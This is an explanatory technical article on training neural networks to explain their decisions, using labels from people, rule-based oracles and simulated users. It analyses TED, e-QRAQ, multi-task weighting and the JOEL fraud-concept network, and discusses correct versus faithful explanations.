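# Training neural networks to explain themselves with labels from simulated users and oracles

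## Explanation labels and where they come from

A neural network that screens loan applications can output a reason with its decision, such as "insufficient salary" beside a refusal. A network trained only on past applications and their outcomes outputs just "approve" or "refuse", which it computes through a long chain of arithmetic that no loan officer could follow. To train it to give reasons as well, someone has to add them to the training data.

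The case comes from *TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2018), an IBM Research paper that compares the network to a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through example applications with the officer and gives the right action and the reason for each. Eventually the officer handles new applications alone and gives similar reasons. Hind and colleagues propose training machines the same way. An ordinary training example pairs the features of a case, X, with a decision, Y. Theirs adds an explanation, E, and a model trained on these triples predicts both Y and E for new cases. The network learned to say "insufficient salary" from the E labels, so its explanations depend on who or what supplied them.

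### Terms

The *predictor* is the network whose answers or actions need explaining. An *explanation label* is the target explanation attached to a training example, the E of the triple. It can be a sentence, or a code if everything an explanation might mention can be listed in advance. Hind and colleagues give four possible grounds for refusing a loan: insufficient salary, too much existing debt, insufficient job stability, and an incomplete application. An applicant who earns too little and owes too much gets the label (1, 1, 0, 0). This label is an *explanation vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers with one entry for each item the explanation might include. A vector is much easier to mark than a sentence because each entry is right or wrong, but a sentence can mention things that whoever wrote the list never thought of.

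*Joint training* means training one network on two losses at once. A loss is a number for how far an output lies from its target, and training adjusts the network's weights to make it smaller. In joint training the total is a weighted sum such as

L = α · L_prediction + (1 − α) · L_explanation

with α between 0 and 1. At least some of the weights serve both outputs, so learning to explain can change how the network predicts, for better or worse. Hind and colleagues took a simpler route in their first experiments. They merged each decision with its reason into a single class ("refuse, insufficient salary"), trained an ordinary classifier on the merged classes, and split its output into two parts afterwards. A follow-up, *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning* (2019), added versions that learn the decision and the explanation as two tasks together.

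An *oracle* is any procedure that returns the correct explanation label by rule, search or measurement. A *simulated user* is a program that takes the person's place in an interaction and computes feedback and explanation labels from its knowledge of the task. *e-QRAQ* (Rosenbaum, Gao and Klinger, 2017) describes one built for a game of reasoning about short stories.

### Three sources of labels

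People can write the labels, as the supervisor does for the loan officer. They can draw on anything they know and write labels for almost any task.

A program can also compute labels from the state of the task. Hind and colleagues did this for tic-tac-toe. Their program tries four rules in order: complete three in a row (reason "Win"), stop the opponent from doing so ("Block"), make two in a row with the third square open ("Threat"), or take an empty square ("Empty"). The first rule that applies supplies both the move and the reason. The program labeled all 4,520 legal unfinished positions, and a small network trained on nine tenths of them gave the right move with the right reason in 96.3% of the rest.

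The reasons in their loan experiment also came from a program. The data covered around 10,000 applications for home equity credit and recorded whether each borrower later fell 90 days behind, but included no reasons. Hind and colleagues trained a rule set on the data, which produced two short rules for telling good borrowers from bad, and took the reasons from those rules. The rules matched the real outcomes only 72% of the time, and the method requires a reason that agrees with every decision, so they changed the outcomes to match the rules wherever the two disagreed. A random forest (a collection of decision trees, so not a neural network) then predicted the reason correctly 99.4% of the time. They concede that this figure may be artificially high. It measures how well a learner can copy a small rule set and provides little evidence about why people fall behind on loans.

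The remaining source is the network itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) run a language model on a question, delete some of the question's words, run the model again and record whether the answer changed. This record is the explanation label, and they train a second copy of the model, or a different model, to predict it. They get other labels by changing the model's internal activations and recording the effect on the output, and by searching for a description of the inputs that activate a given internal feature.

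Li and colleagues write their procedure as a function T(M, q) = E, which takes a model M and a question q about that model and returns an explanation E. The tic-tac-toe program takes only a board position, so two networks that choose the same move in quite different ways get the same label. Labels that people write for a dataset also don't depend on the model.

### Correct and faithful explanations

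*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) warns against confusing correct explanations with faithful ones. A *correct* explanation gives a sound argument for the answer. When there is an explanation label, an explanation is correct if it matches the label. A *faithful* explanation states what actually produced the network's output.

An explanation can be correct without being faithful, as an extended version of an example from Li and colleagues shows. A multiple-choice question asks about the first US president, and the prompt also contains the words "Hint: B". Option B is George Washington, and the model chooses it, explaining that "Washington took office in 1789, before any other president." This explanation is correct. But if the model switches to C when the hint is deleted, then the hint had decided the answer, and the explanation was not faithful. "The prompt contained a hint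 for B" would have been faithful, but it gives no historical reason why B is the right answer.

This gap was smaller in older systems. MYCIN, a rule-based medical program, could answer a "why" question by showing the rules it was applying, and those rules both justified its conclusions and produced them. Its explanation system dates from 1977, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats MYCIN as a forerunner of models that explain themselves. A neural network has no such rules to show, and training it on correct labels does not by itself make its explanations faithful. Hind and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to replicate a human expert's reasoning, leaving other methods to probe the model's own.

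### Two purposes

Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the labels are for. One purpose is to help the network learn. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) lists the gains that researchers have looked for: the same accuracy from fewer examples or less annotation time, better results on data unlike the training data, and less reliance on accidental patterns. For this purpose faithfulness matters little, because the test is whether the network's predictions improve, even if nobody reads its explanations. The labels only have to carry useful information about the task. The gains can be small. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, adding reasons raised the accuracy of the moves from 96.5% to 97.4%, or about four more correct moves on a test set of roughly 450 positions.

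The other purpose is to inform a reader. Camburu's list of readers includes the patients and clients whom a decision affects, the doctors and judges who use the system, and the developers who have to repair it. A correct explanation serves a trainee who wants to learn the bank's lending policy well. But suppose the network refused an applicant because of his postcode, and the explanation was "insufficient salary". If he finds a better-paid job and applies again, the network will refuse him again. His salary may have been a good ground for refusal under the bank's policy, but the explanation still misled him about what to change. It would also mislead a developer looking for the fault.

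### Why programs supplied the labels

It takes people time to explain their labels. Hartmann and Sonntag report that when Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators in 2007 to mark the passages that supported their classification of a document, this took twice as long as classifying alone. They suspect that writing out a reason takes even longer, but they found no measurement of it. People can also assign a correct label without being able to explain it well, since explaining takes deeper knowledge. Some reasons are also hard to recover later. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), a later paper on the IBM framework, gives the example of a loan default, which is on record but hard to explain from the loan application alone.

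Rosenbaum and colleagues called labeling large numbers of examples "difficult and tedious" and not easily left to unskilled workers. In 2017 they wrote that they knew of no question-answering or reasoning dataset with explanations in natural language. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, lists two from about that time, one tiny and the other confined to algebra. The first has 363 science exam questions with explanations from Jansen and colleagues, whose work on such questions dates from 2016. The second has about 101,000 algebra problems with worded solutions, which Ling and colleagues published in 2017.

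A program can avoid the shortage by labeling every example it generates, which takes little effort, and it always gives the same reason for the same situation. This only works if the task is small enough for somebody to write down complete rules for it, or if a real task is changed until such rules fit, as happened with the loans.

People did write explanations in bulk soon afterwards. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid 6,325 crowd workers to explain about 570,000 pairs of sentences, in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. One worker explained that a man leaning over a pickup truck must be touching a truck because leaning over it implies touching it. Workers had to redo 11% of the explanations because they followed an empty template, and the researchers still estimated an error rate of 9.62% from a sample of 1,000. Explanations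 were harder to get right than answers from the second sentence alone. A network that saw only that sentence used telltale words to name the right relation in 66 of 100 cases, but a network with the same restriction scored under 7 out of 100 for its explanations. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) then removed the need for any special architecture. The researchers put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained a pretrained language model to write a single string containing its answer, then "explanation:", then the reason ("negative explanation: the acting was terrible"). The loss function didn't change, and the same training run could include examples with and without explanations. By 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović had counted 65 datasets with explanations in text, and for more than 90% of them the labels came from human annotators. Quality varied a great deal. In one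 dataset, Narang and colleagues found "health complications" given as the explanation for the answer "printer" to a question about what one fills with ink to print.

### What is scarce now

Language models now write fluent explanations of their answers, often without being asked, so getting a readable explanation from a network no longer requires half a million crowd-written examples. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call these explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". Plausible here means convincing to people or close to how people reason. They cite studies in which readers found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

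Such explanations do carry some information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior. They helped for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them.

Training a network to explain itself faithfully requires labels that are known to be true of that network, and these are still scarce. Crowd workers cannot write them because they never see the computation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that a model's reasoning has no observable ground truth, so any faithfulness label rests on a proxy. Li and colleagues' measurements are one way to get many labels, and tens of thousands of them were enough to train explainers that handled new questions. But deleting "Hint: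 B" from a prompt only establishes whether the hint made a difference and leaves the rest of the computation undescribed. Sun also notes that deletion can leave a prompt unlike anything the model met in training, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

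## How a simulated user produces explanations

The tic-tac-toe program labeled a fixed list of board positions. Rosenbaum and colleagues' e-QRAQ simulator computes its labels during a conversation with the network, so each explanation depends on the questions the network has asked so far and what it has learned from the replies.

### The QRAQ game

The simulator extends QRAQ ("Query, Reason, and Answer Questions"), a game that Guo, Klinger and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning to Query, Reason, and Answer Questions on Ambiguous Texts*. One player, the User, is a script that presents a short story about people moving between places, with variables such as `$v` in place of some of the names, and asks a question about the story. The other, the Agent, is the network, so it is the predictor here. At each turn the Agent either asks who a variable stands for or answers the question. It should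 ask only about variables that would narrow down the possible answers, and answer as soon as only one remains. In ordinary text, a spelling mistake, the word "somebody" or a phrase like "Emma's sibling" can obscure a name in the same way.

Guo and colleagues trained networks on the game by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards for good ones. They also trained the same networks on the correct moves to find an upper bound on those results. QRAQ could therefore already supply the right question and the right answer, and e-QRAQ adds the reasons for them.

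In Rosenbaum and colleagues' first example, Hannah and Emma start in the office, John in the park, and Bob and George in the square. Hannah picks up a gift (event E1), and five moves follow.

| Event | Who moves | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | `$v` | office | park |
| E3 | `$w` | park | bank |
| E4 | `$x` | office | square |
| E5 | Emma | square | bank |
| E6 | `$y` | square | bank |

The question is where the gift is now, and the gift goes wherever Hannah goes. E5 shows that `$v` is Hannah, although Rosenbaum and colleagues comment that `$v` is either Hannah or Emma and that the Agent can't tell which. Their comment is right only for a reader who has got no further than E2. Emma leaves the square in E5. She started in the office, and the only move into the square is E4, so `$x` is Emma. She was therefore still in the office at E4, which means Hannah left for the park in E2. Hannah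 and John are then both in the park, and one of them, `$w`, goes on to the bank. The gift is at the bank if `$w` is Hannah and still in the park if `$w` is John. `$y` is Bob or George and doesn't affect the answer.

This derivation needs two assumptions that the paper doesn't state: people move only when the story reports it, and two variables can stand for the same person. Without the second assumption, `$w` would have to be John, since `$v` is already Hannah, and the Agent would have nothing to ask.

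### Possible answers and relevant variables

At every turn, the simulator produces two lists. The *possible answers* are those that the story and the replies so far still allow. The *relevant variables* are those whose values, if known, would shorten that list. Rosenbaum and colleagues do not give the algorithm that computes the lists, but the following reconstruction reproduces the ones in their examples.

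1. Go through every way of assigning names to the variables and keep the assignments that fit the story, in which whoever leaves a place was there beforehand. Call this set A.
2. Play the story through under each assignment in A and note the answer to the question. The distinct answers are the possible answers, P(A).
3. Take each variable z and each name n that it could still stand for. Keep only the assignments in A with z = n and collect their answers again. If this gives fewer answers than P(A) for at least one n, then z is relevant.

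When the Agent learns the value of a variable, the assignments that conflict with it drop out of A, and the procedure runs again.

For the gift story, step 1 leaves four assignments. `$v` is Hannah and `$x` is Emma in all of them.

| `$w` | `$y` | Where the gift is |
|---|---|---|
| John | Bob | park |
| John | George | park |
| Hannah | Bob | bank |
| Hannah | George | bank |

The possible answers are park and bank. Only `$w` is relevant, because fixing it leaves one answer. Fixing `$y` leaves both answers, and asking for `$v` or `$x` removes no rows.

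Deleting E5 makes the problem much harder. Emma no longer has to be `$x`, twelve assignments fit the story instead of four, and the gift could also be in the square. The best next question now depends on the last reply. If the Agent asks for `$v` and learns that it is Hannah, only `$w` still matters. If `$v` is Emma, then Hannah went to the square, and only `$y` still matters. A single list of relevant variables for the whole story would be wrong after the first reply, so the simulator has to compute a new one at each turn.

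The shortened story also shows that the definition of relevance is ambiguous. Rosenbaum and colleagues call a variable relevant if asking for it "will reduce the potential answer set", but they don't say whether its true value must do this or whether one possible value is enough. Learning that `$y` is Bob leaves all three places open, but learning that `$y` is Hannah leaves only the bank. Step 3 counts `$y` as relevant because one of its possible values would help. A simulator that used the true value would label `$y` irrelevant whenever it was Bob, and the Agent could not infer that label from the story. Both readings give the same labels in the paper's own examples.

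*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), a test for language models, has since generalized this kind of problem by treating a question with missing information as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, the values each can take, constraints on how the values combine, the values already given, and a target variable to solve for. A set of variables is *sufficient* if learning their values would determine the target. Every problem in *QuestBench* can be solved by learning the value of one more variable. A program can find that variable by checking the variables one at a time or by searching backward from the target. The gift story is a problem of this kind, with `$w` as the sufficient variable.

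*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the form to problems where several variables are missing at once. It measures how much is missing by k, the size of the smallest sufficient set. For the gift story, k is 1. Without E5, k is 3, because no two variables settle the answer in every case, though an Agent that chose its second question based on the first reply would still need only two questions. Relevance in e-QRAQ is a weaker condition than sufficiency, because a relevant variable only has to rule something out.

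### The two outputs, U and U*

The simulator gives the Agent two kinds of explanation. *U\** is the description of the current state, made up of the possible answers and the relevant variables. *U* is a sentence or two in plain English explaining why the Agent's last move was good or bad.

Both appear in the paper's second example. Silvia and Maria are in the porch, `$V0` goes from the porch to the boudoir, and the question is where Maria is. The Agent asks who `$V0` is, and the User replies that it is Silvia.

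| | Before the query | After the query |
|---|---|---|
| People `$V0` could be | Silvia, Maria | Silvia |
| U*: possible answers | porch, boudoir | porch |
| U*: relevant variables | `$V0` | none |

The U explanation for this turn describes the query as helpful and explains that `$V0` is not Maria, so Maria cannot be in the boudoir. The Agent then answers "porch", and the User confirms the answer. The content of U depends on the type of move.

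| The Agent's move | What U contains |
|---|---|
| Asks for a variable that is not in the story | A statement that the variable does not occur |
| Asks for an irrelevant variable | The reason why the story's protagonist cannot be the person behind it |
| Asks for a relevant variable | The inference that its value allows |
| Answers while several answers are possible | A statement that this was a guess, with the relevant variables and possible answers |
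| Answers when only one answer is possible | Whether the answer is right, and the correct one if it is wrong |

The explanation for irrelevant queries does not seem to cover every case. In the gift story the protagonist is presumably Hannah, since she has the gift. Asking for `$y` is useless because `$y` cannot be Hannah, so the explanation fits. Asking for `$v` is also useless, but only because E5 has already identified `$v` as Hannah, so an explanation that `$v` cannot be Hannah would be false. Rosenbaum and colleagues show no sample of this type of feedback, so the simulator may handle the case in some way they don't describe.

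U also distinguishes known answers from guesses. In a third example, Paul and Charles are in the attic, `$V4` goes from there to the porch, and the question is where Charles is. The Agent uses a turn on `$V1`, which does not occur in the story, and U* does not change. The Agent then answers "porch", which is correct, but U calls it a guess because Charles could still have been in the attic. Rosenbaum and colleagues present the exchange as unsuccessful.

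Huang and colleagues found a similar distinction useful for language models. They report that on MediQ, a benchmark of medical dialogues, a model with 30 billion parameters gets roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete information it starts with. Because a model can score well without asking any questions, they also record whether the information it has gathered determines the answer, regardless of the answer it gives. The models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, often stopped asking too soon. On logic problems with two missing variables, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. Yet models solved the logic problems correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing values, so their difficulty was in asking for those values. U* has a separate list for each skill. Its list of possible answers shows whether it is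 time to answer, and its list of relevant variables shows what to ask.

### The interaction loop

An episode starts when the User presents a problem, which is the first state, S. The Agent outputs an action a and an explanation e for that state. The next step depends on the training mode.

In supervised mode, the User returns the correct action a_T and the correct explanation e_T, and the Agent trains on the state with both as labels. In reinforcement mode, the User returns two numbers, a reward r_a for the action and a reward r_e for the explanation. The Agent never sees the correct outputs, so it has to learn by trial which outputs earn higher rewards. Because the rewards are separate, a good action can still earn a reward when its explanation is bad. Rosenbaum and colleagues give no formula for r_e, and their own experiments used supervised mode.

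The User also scores a and e against the correct versions, both during and outside training. The Agent's action then moves the game to its next state, and the loop repeats until the Agent answers the question.

The Agent's own action determines the next state, even in supervised mode, where the User has just supplied a better action. If the Agent queries `$y` unnecessarily in the gift story, it gets a label for the resulting state, in which `$w` is still unknown. A dataset recorded from perfect play would not contain this state, but the simulator can label it because it computes explanations during the game.

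Rosenbaum and colleagues say that e can be either U or U*, but in the loop they describe, U is harder to learn than U*. The Agent has to output e together with its action, before the User replies. In the second example, U includes the fact that `$V0` is Silvia, which the Agent doesn't yet have when it asks its question. It could learn to write "this query was helpful", but it would have to guess the rest. U* for the same state follows entirely from the story. Rosenbaum and colleagues trained the network in the paper on U* alone and left training on U for later work.

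### What the simulated user has access to

The script has access to the full story, the names the variables stand for, and every move in the conversation. Its labels are exact unless the program has a bug, but a program like this only works for tasks with complete rules.

A language model can play a user in much less restricted tasks, but it makes mistakes. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, annotators checked conversations with simulated customers and found that the customer made errors in 40% of retail, 47% of airline and 16% of telecom conversations. Most of the errors were harmless, but in 12%, 13% and 6% of conversations respectively they made the task impossible to complete. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools on a user's behalf, reports 4 wrong replies out of 312, or 1.3%. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks,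 because the first is a share of conversations and the second a share of single replies. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.3% per reply would put at least one error into about one in eight conversations of ten replies. Such errors make benchmark scores less accurate, and they would become training targets if the simulated user's replies were used as explanation labels.

Neither kind of simulated user has access to the network's computation. The e-QRAQ script receives only an action and an explanation from the Agent, so its labels have the same limit as those for tic-tac-toe. In the second example, a network that asks for any variable it comes across gets the same explanations as one that keeps track of Silvia and Maria. U tells both that the query was helpful because it showed that Maria could not be in the boudoir, although the first network would have asked the same question if the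 story had been about Charles.

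## Training on explanation vectors

U\* is the simulator's description of what follows from the story so far. All the items in its two lists come from a fixed vocabulary of places and variables, so a vector can represent each list. Rosenbaum and colleagues trained one network to output such a vector along with the Agent's next move.

### The e-QRAQ network

They started from an end-to-end memory network, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues published in 2015. The network stores each sentence of a story as a vector and turns the question into a vector too. It compares the question vector with every sentence vector, gives the closest matches the most weight, and adds the weighted sum of the sentence vectors to the question vector. Each round of lookup is called a *hop*, and the next hop starts from the updated question vector. In the gift story, the first hop might give the most weight to the sentence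 where Hannah picks up the gift, and the second could then match sentences about where she was.

The diagram of the e-QRAQ network shows four hops. Rosenbaum and colleagues concatenated the vectors from all the hops and fed the result through two more layers to produce the explanation. The move and the explanation therefore depend on the same lookups, but as they describe the network, neither output feeds into the other.

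To make the target for the explanation, they gave each item a one-hot code, which is a vector with a 1 in that item's position and 0 everywhere else, and added up the codes:

x_e = Σ onehot(w), over all items w in the explanation

In the gift story, the target for the possible answers has a 1 for "park", a 1 for "bank" and 0 for every other word. The target for the relevant variables has a single 1, for `$w`. The two kinds of list had separate experiments, so no network had to learn both. The loss was

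L = CE(x_i, x̂_i) + ‖x_e − x̂_e‖²

where a hat marks the network's own output. The first term is the cross-entropy on the move, which is large when the network gives the correct move a low probability. The second is the squared error on the explanation: take the difference between target and output at each position, square it, and add up the squares. There is no α to balance the two terms. In testing, an item counted as part of the network's explanation if its output exceeded 0.5.

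### Possible answers and relevant variables compared

Training lasted 50 epochs of 1,000 problems each, and more than five runs gave nearly identical results. The two kinds of explanation differed enormously.

| | Possible answers | Relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| F-score of the explanations | .9 | .09 |
| Effect on learning to choose moves | None | About four times slower |
| Accuracy of the moves that depend on this list | Over .9 (answering) | About .5 (querying) |

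The F-score combines precision (the share of the network's listed items that are correct) and recall (the share of all correct items that it listed). It is high only if both are high.

As the table shows, the network was good at answering and at explaining possible answers, but bad at querying and at explaining relevant variables. Rosenbaum and colleagues conclude that the quality of the explanations "strongly correlates" with the quality of the algorithm the network executes.

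This is a lot to conclude from two data points, one for each kind of explanation, since any two points lie on a line. A better test would have been to check whether the network listed the right variables more often on stories where it asked the right question than on stories where it didn't, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The relevant-variable result is also a special case, because that explanation nearly repeats the action. When the Agent should ask a question, the correct questions are exactly the relevant variables. The network therefore has to learn nearly the same target twice, so its explanations and actions would correlate somewhat even if it had learned nothing about reasons.

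That overlap makes the score of .09 harder to understand. If the explanation had named the variable the network was about to ask for, and queries were right half the time, the average F-score would have been .5 with one relevant variable. With three relevant variables, a correct query would have had perfect precision but a recall of one third, so the average would have been .25. The explanation output did far worse. Part of the gap may come from differences between runs, because the paper doesn't specify which run had the query accuracy of .5, and training on relevant variables made the moves worse. But the explanation score fell by a factor of ten between the two lists while the accuracy of the moves fell by a factor of two, so weak reasoning about queries is unlikely to be the only cause.

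### What squared error and a threshold do to an uncertain network

The way the researchers read the vector may be another cause. Suppose that, given everything the network has extracted from the story, a variable belongs on the list with probability p. Its target is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and an output of o has the expected squared error

p(1 − o)² + (1 − p)o²

The derivative with respect to o is 2(o − p), so the error is smallest when o = p. Training on squared error therefore pushes each output toward a probability.

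If a story has four variables, one of them relevant, and the network cannot tell which, its best output is 0.25 for each. None of these exceeds 0.5, so its explanation is an empty list with a recall of zero, even though the network has ruled out every other word in the vocabulary. Moves have no such threshold. The network makes the move with the highest score, however low, so with the same information it would ask the right question one time in four. The same uncertainty therefore hurts the explanation more than the move. The effect would be largest for the relevant variables, because the network got about half of its queries wrong but few of its answers.

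Rosenbaum and colleagues did not test this possible cause, but two details in their paper count against it. First, they tried other thresholds, including the average of the output vector's values, and found that 0.5 worked best. With four outputs at 0.25 and a vocabulary of 50 words, the average would be 0.02, so all four variables would pass, giving a recall of 1, a precision of .25 and an F-score of .4. Second, they report that precision and recall stayed close to the F-score in every experiment. If the outputs were good estimates of probabilities, the few that exceeded 0.5 would be correct more than half the time, so precision should have been well above .09.

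Neither detail rules out the cause. They may have chosen a single threshold for both kinds of list, in which case the possible answers could have determined it. If they scored each problem separately and gave an empty list zero for both precision and recall, both scores would fall together. The raw outputs would show which explanation is right, but the paper includes only the scores.

### TED: one class for each decision and reason

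TED needs no threshold, because Hind and colleagues' classifier picks the merged class with the highest score, such as "refuse, insufficient salary". For tic-tac-toe, nine squares and four reasons make 36 classes. The network takes 19 inputs describing the board and whose turn it is, has one hidden layer of 200 units, and outputs a score for each class.

| | Decisions, trained without reasons | Decisions, trained with reasons | Reasons |
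|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Loan repayment | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

For tic-tac-toe, a position counts as correct in the last column only if both the move and the rule are right. The network therefore gave the right move but the wrong rule in about five test positions (1.1%).

The loan figures are less informative because Hind and colleagues had altered the outcomes to fit the rules. They used eight reasons, two for good borrowers and six for bad ones. Each reason belongs to only one decision, so a classifier that gets the reason right also gets the decision right. The reasons are a more detailed version of the decisions, so it isn't surprising that they helped slightly.

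Merging prevents the classifier from giving a reason that conflicts with its decision. No training example pairs "approve" with "insufficient salary", so that class doesn't exist. But every combination of reasons needs its own class. The four grounds for refusing a loan give 15 combinations, and 20 grounds would give more than a million. The e-QRAQ vector would need only 20 entries for 20 grounds, but each entry has to pass the threshold separately.

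### Weighting the explanation loss

Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, kept decisions and reasons apart and varied how much the reasons counted. Their multi-task network has shared early layers and separate final layers for the label and the explanation, and it minimizes

L = L_label + λ · L_explanation

Another method looks up similar cases. It uses the 64 activations of the network's last hidden layer as each example's position. For a new case, it finds the nearest training examples and averages their labels and explanations. Further training on pairs of examples can improve these positions by moving examples with similar labels or explanations closer together and others farther apart.

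One of their datasets consists of 2,600 photographs of skin lesions in three diagnostic classes. A person without medical expertise sorted the photographs into 47 groups of lesions that looked alike, and each photograph's group served as its explanation. People made these labels, so the experiment doesn't test labels from programs, but it does show the effect of the weight λ.

| Training | Diagnosis correct | Group correct |
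|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 70.5% | n/a |
| Group only | 66.3% | 41.1% |
| Both, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 28.4% |
| Both, λ = 1 | 65.4% | 44.7% |
| Both, λ = 25 | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Both, λ = 500 | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Similar cases, pairs matched by diagnosis | 71.8% | 16.2% |
| Similar cases, pairs matched by group | 73.3% | 33.7% |

*Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, the shorter version of the paper, reports the same results. They don't fit well with the idea that good explanations go with good predictions. The method with the second-best diagnoses in the table had by far the worst explanations, and the network with the best explanations diagnosed worse than one trained without any. None of the diagnoses were very good, since benign moles make up 67% of the dataset and always answering "benign mole" would be about as accurate as several of these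 networks.

Codella and colleagues also used about 10,000 photographs that people had rated for beauty and for 11 related attributes. The label was the overall rating, and the explanation was the list of attribute scores. They sorted the ratings into three bins of about equal size. A network trained on ratings alone chose the right bin for 41.4% of the test photographs, and joint training with λ at 1,000 raised this to 47.3%. Increasing λ to 2,500 gave the explanations more weight, but they became worse and accuracy fell to 31.9%, which is no better than guessing.

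Looking up similar cases did better still, reaching 52.6% when the pairs reflected both ratings and attributes. Most of that gain did not come from explanations, since pairs chosen by rating alone already reached 51.1%.

Such gains can easily arise by chance in the smallest dataset, which covers the smell of molecules. The best method predicted pleasantness correctly for 65% of the test molecules, against 52% for a random forest without explanations. But the test set had only 69 molecules, so the difference is nine molecules. The same method got 45% when it used 20 neighbors instead of one.

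The e-QRAQ experiment tested only one setting, with both losses at full weight. A lower weight on the loss for the relevant variables might have reduced or eliminated the fourfold slowdown, so the result doesn't show that learning to explain queries has to interfere with learning to make them.

### How far rule-made reasons stretch

The first TED experiments had clean labels, few reasons and an explanation for every example. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* relaxed these conditions one at a time. The researchers wrote rules for two datasets and replaced the original decisions with those the rules implied. One dataset was the home equity loans again. The other described 9,999 employees, and its 26 rules, mostly from a manager with 17 years of experience, identified who might leave and why (for example, "promotion lag" or "disappointing evaluation").

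In the loan example, the reason for a refusal comes from the conditions the applicant fails. The first rule approves an applicant who uses at most 60% of their credit limit, has paid more than 85% of past credit agreements without delay, has accounts averaging more than four years old, and has had no late payments in the last year. The second approves anyone who uses at most 40% of their limit and has made no credit inquiries for two years. An applicant with medium debt and a short credit history fails both rules, and the reason for refusal is those two facts. If the applicant also had a late payment last year, the reason doesn't mention it, because the basic set of nine reasons includes only the first condition that fails in the first rule. The researchers expanded the set to more than 30 reasons by letting a refusal list more of the failed conditions.

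They tested four classifiers with merged classes. A random forest stayed close to 100% accurate on both decisions and reasons, however many reasons there were. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, was less accurate but steady, and adding reasons improved its decisions by up to 3.2 percentage points. A support vector machine and LightGBM, which builds decision trees that each correct the previous ones, became unstable with many classes, and their average accuracy on reasons sometimes fell to 50%. LightGBM's decisions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than when it predicted decisions alone.

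To imitate disagreement between loan officers, the researchers added noise by blurring the boundaries between categories, such as medium and high debt, or by occasionally moving an applicant into the neighboring category. They compared the classifiers with an oracle that applied the original rules without noise, and the random forest and LightGBM came very close to it. They also removed most of the reasons from the training data, trained a model to predict the missing ones from the features and the decision, and passed the completed data to TED. With only 10% of the reasons left, accuracy fell slightly for every classifier except the support vector machine, and even with 1% the fall was moderate.

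That last result would matter most in practice, because collecting reasons takes a lot of work. The researchers suggest it was possible because their reasons follow simple logic and take few examples to learn. Reasons from people might take many more. Also, none of the four classifiers is a neural network. The researchers expected tree-based methods to have an advantage, since decision trees split cases at thresholds, as the rules do. So the study is evidence that tree-based classifiers can recover rules from few examples, but it doesn't show how a neural network would do.

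### JOEL: from a company's rules to an analyst's concepts

In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020), Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that detects payment fraud, tried labels made by rules on a real task and then checked them against people. Their network, JOEL, decides whether a payment is fraudulent and also outputs a vector of concepts such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history".

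The retailer's existing fraud system had hundreds of rules, and the researchers linked them to concepts through 300 associations that fraud specialists checked. For example, if a customer had tried several cards in the past week, the payment got the labels "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". This let the researchers label 9.3 million payments without anyone reviewing them individually.

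JOEL's layers are chained: the hidden layers feed a concept layer, and the decision layer receives only the concept layer's output. Other researchers call this design a concept bottleneck model. The researchers trained 71 chained networks and, for comparison, 71 networks with two parallel outputs, much like the e-QRAQ network. With false alarms limited to 3% of honest payments, the best chained network caught 22.8% of the fraud. The best parallel network caught just under 20% and ranked twelfth overall, although some parallel networks predicted the concepts better.

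Balayan and colleagues evaluated the concept predictions with the AUC, the probability that the network gives a higher score to a payment that has the concept than to one that doesn't. Guessing at random would give an AUC of .5. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a network whose outputs are all low but in the right order still gets an AUC of 1. The same measure would have shown whether the e-QRAQ network had ranked its variables correctly.

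They then asked three fraud analysts to label 1,561 payments by hand. They tested JOEL on 561 of these, first as it was and then after further training on the other 1,000. The table shows five of the twelve concepts.

| Concept | Rule-made labels | Analysts' labels | Analysts' labels, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | .850 | .291 | .712 |
| Suspicious IP | .919 | .476 | .722 |
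| High speed ordering | .947 | .737 | .687 |
| Suspicious customer | .940 | .462 | .364 |
| Good customer history | .837 | .425 | .327 |
| Mean of all twelve | .845 | .539 | .613 |

The network had learned the rules well, but on average its concepts matched the analysts' barely better than chance. For "suspicious items", it ranked payments in roughly the opposite order to the analysts. Further training improved most concepts but made four worse, which the researchers suggest may be because the analysts understood the concepts differently from one another. The analysts' labels are also an imperfect standard, since their decisions about fraud were right only 60 to 64% of the time in a small check. Still, the network's score of .845 against rule-made labels was a poor guide to whether an expert would give the same reasons. The TED experiments did not include such a comparison, because the same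 rules produced both the training and test labels.

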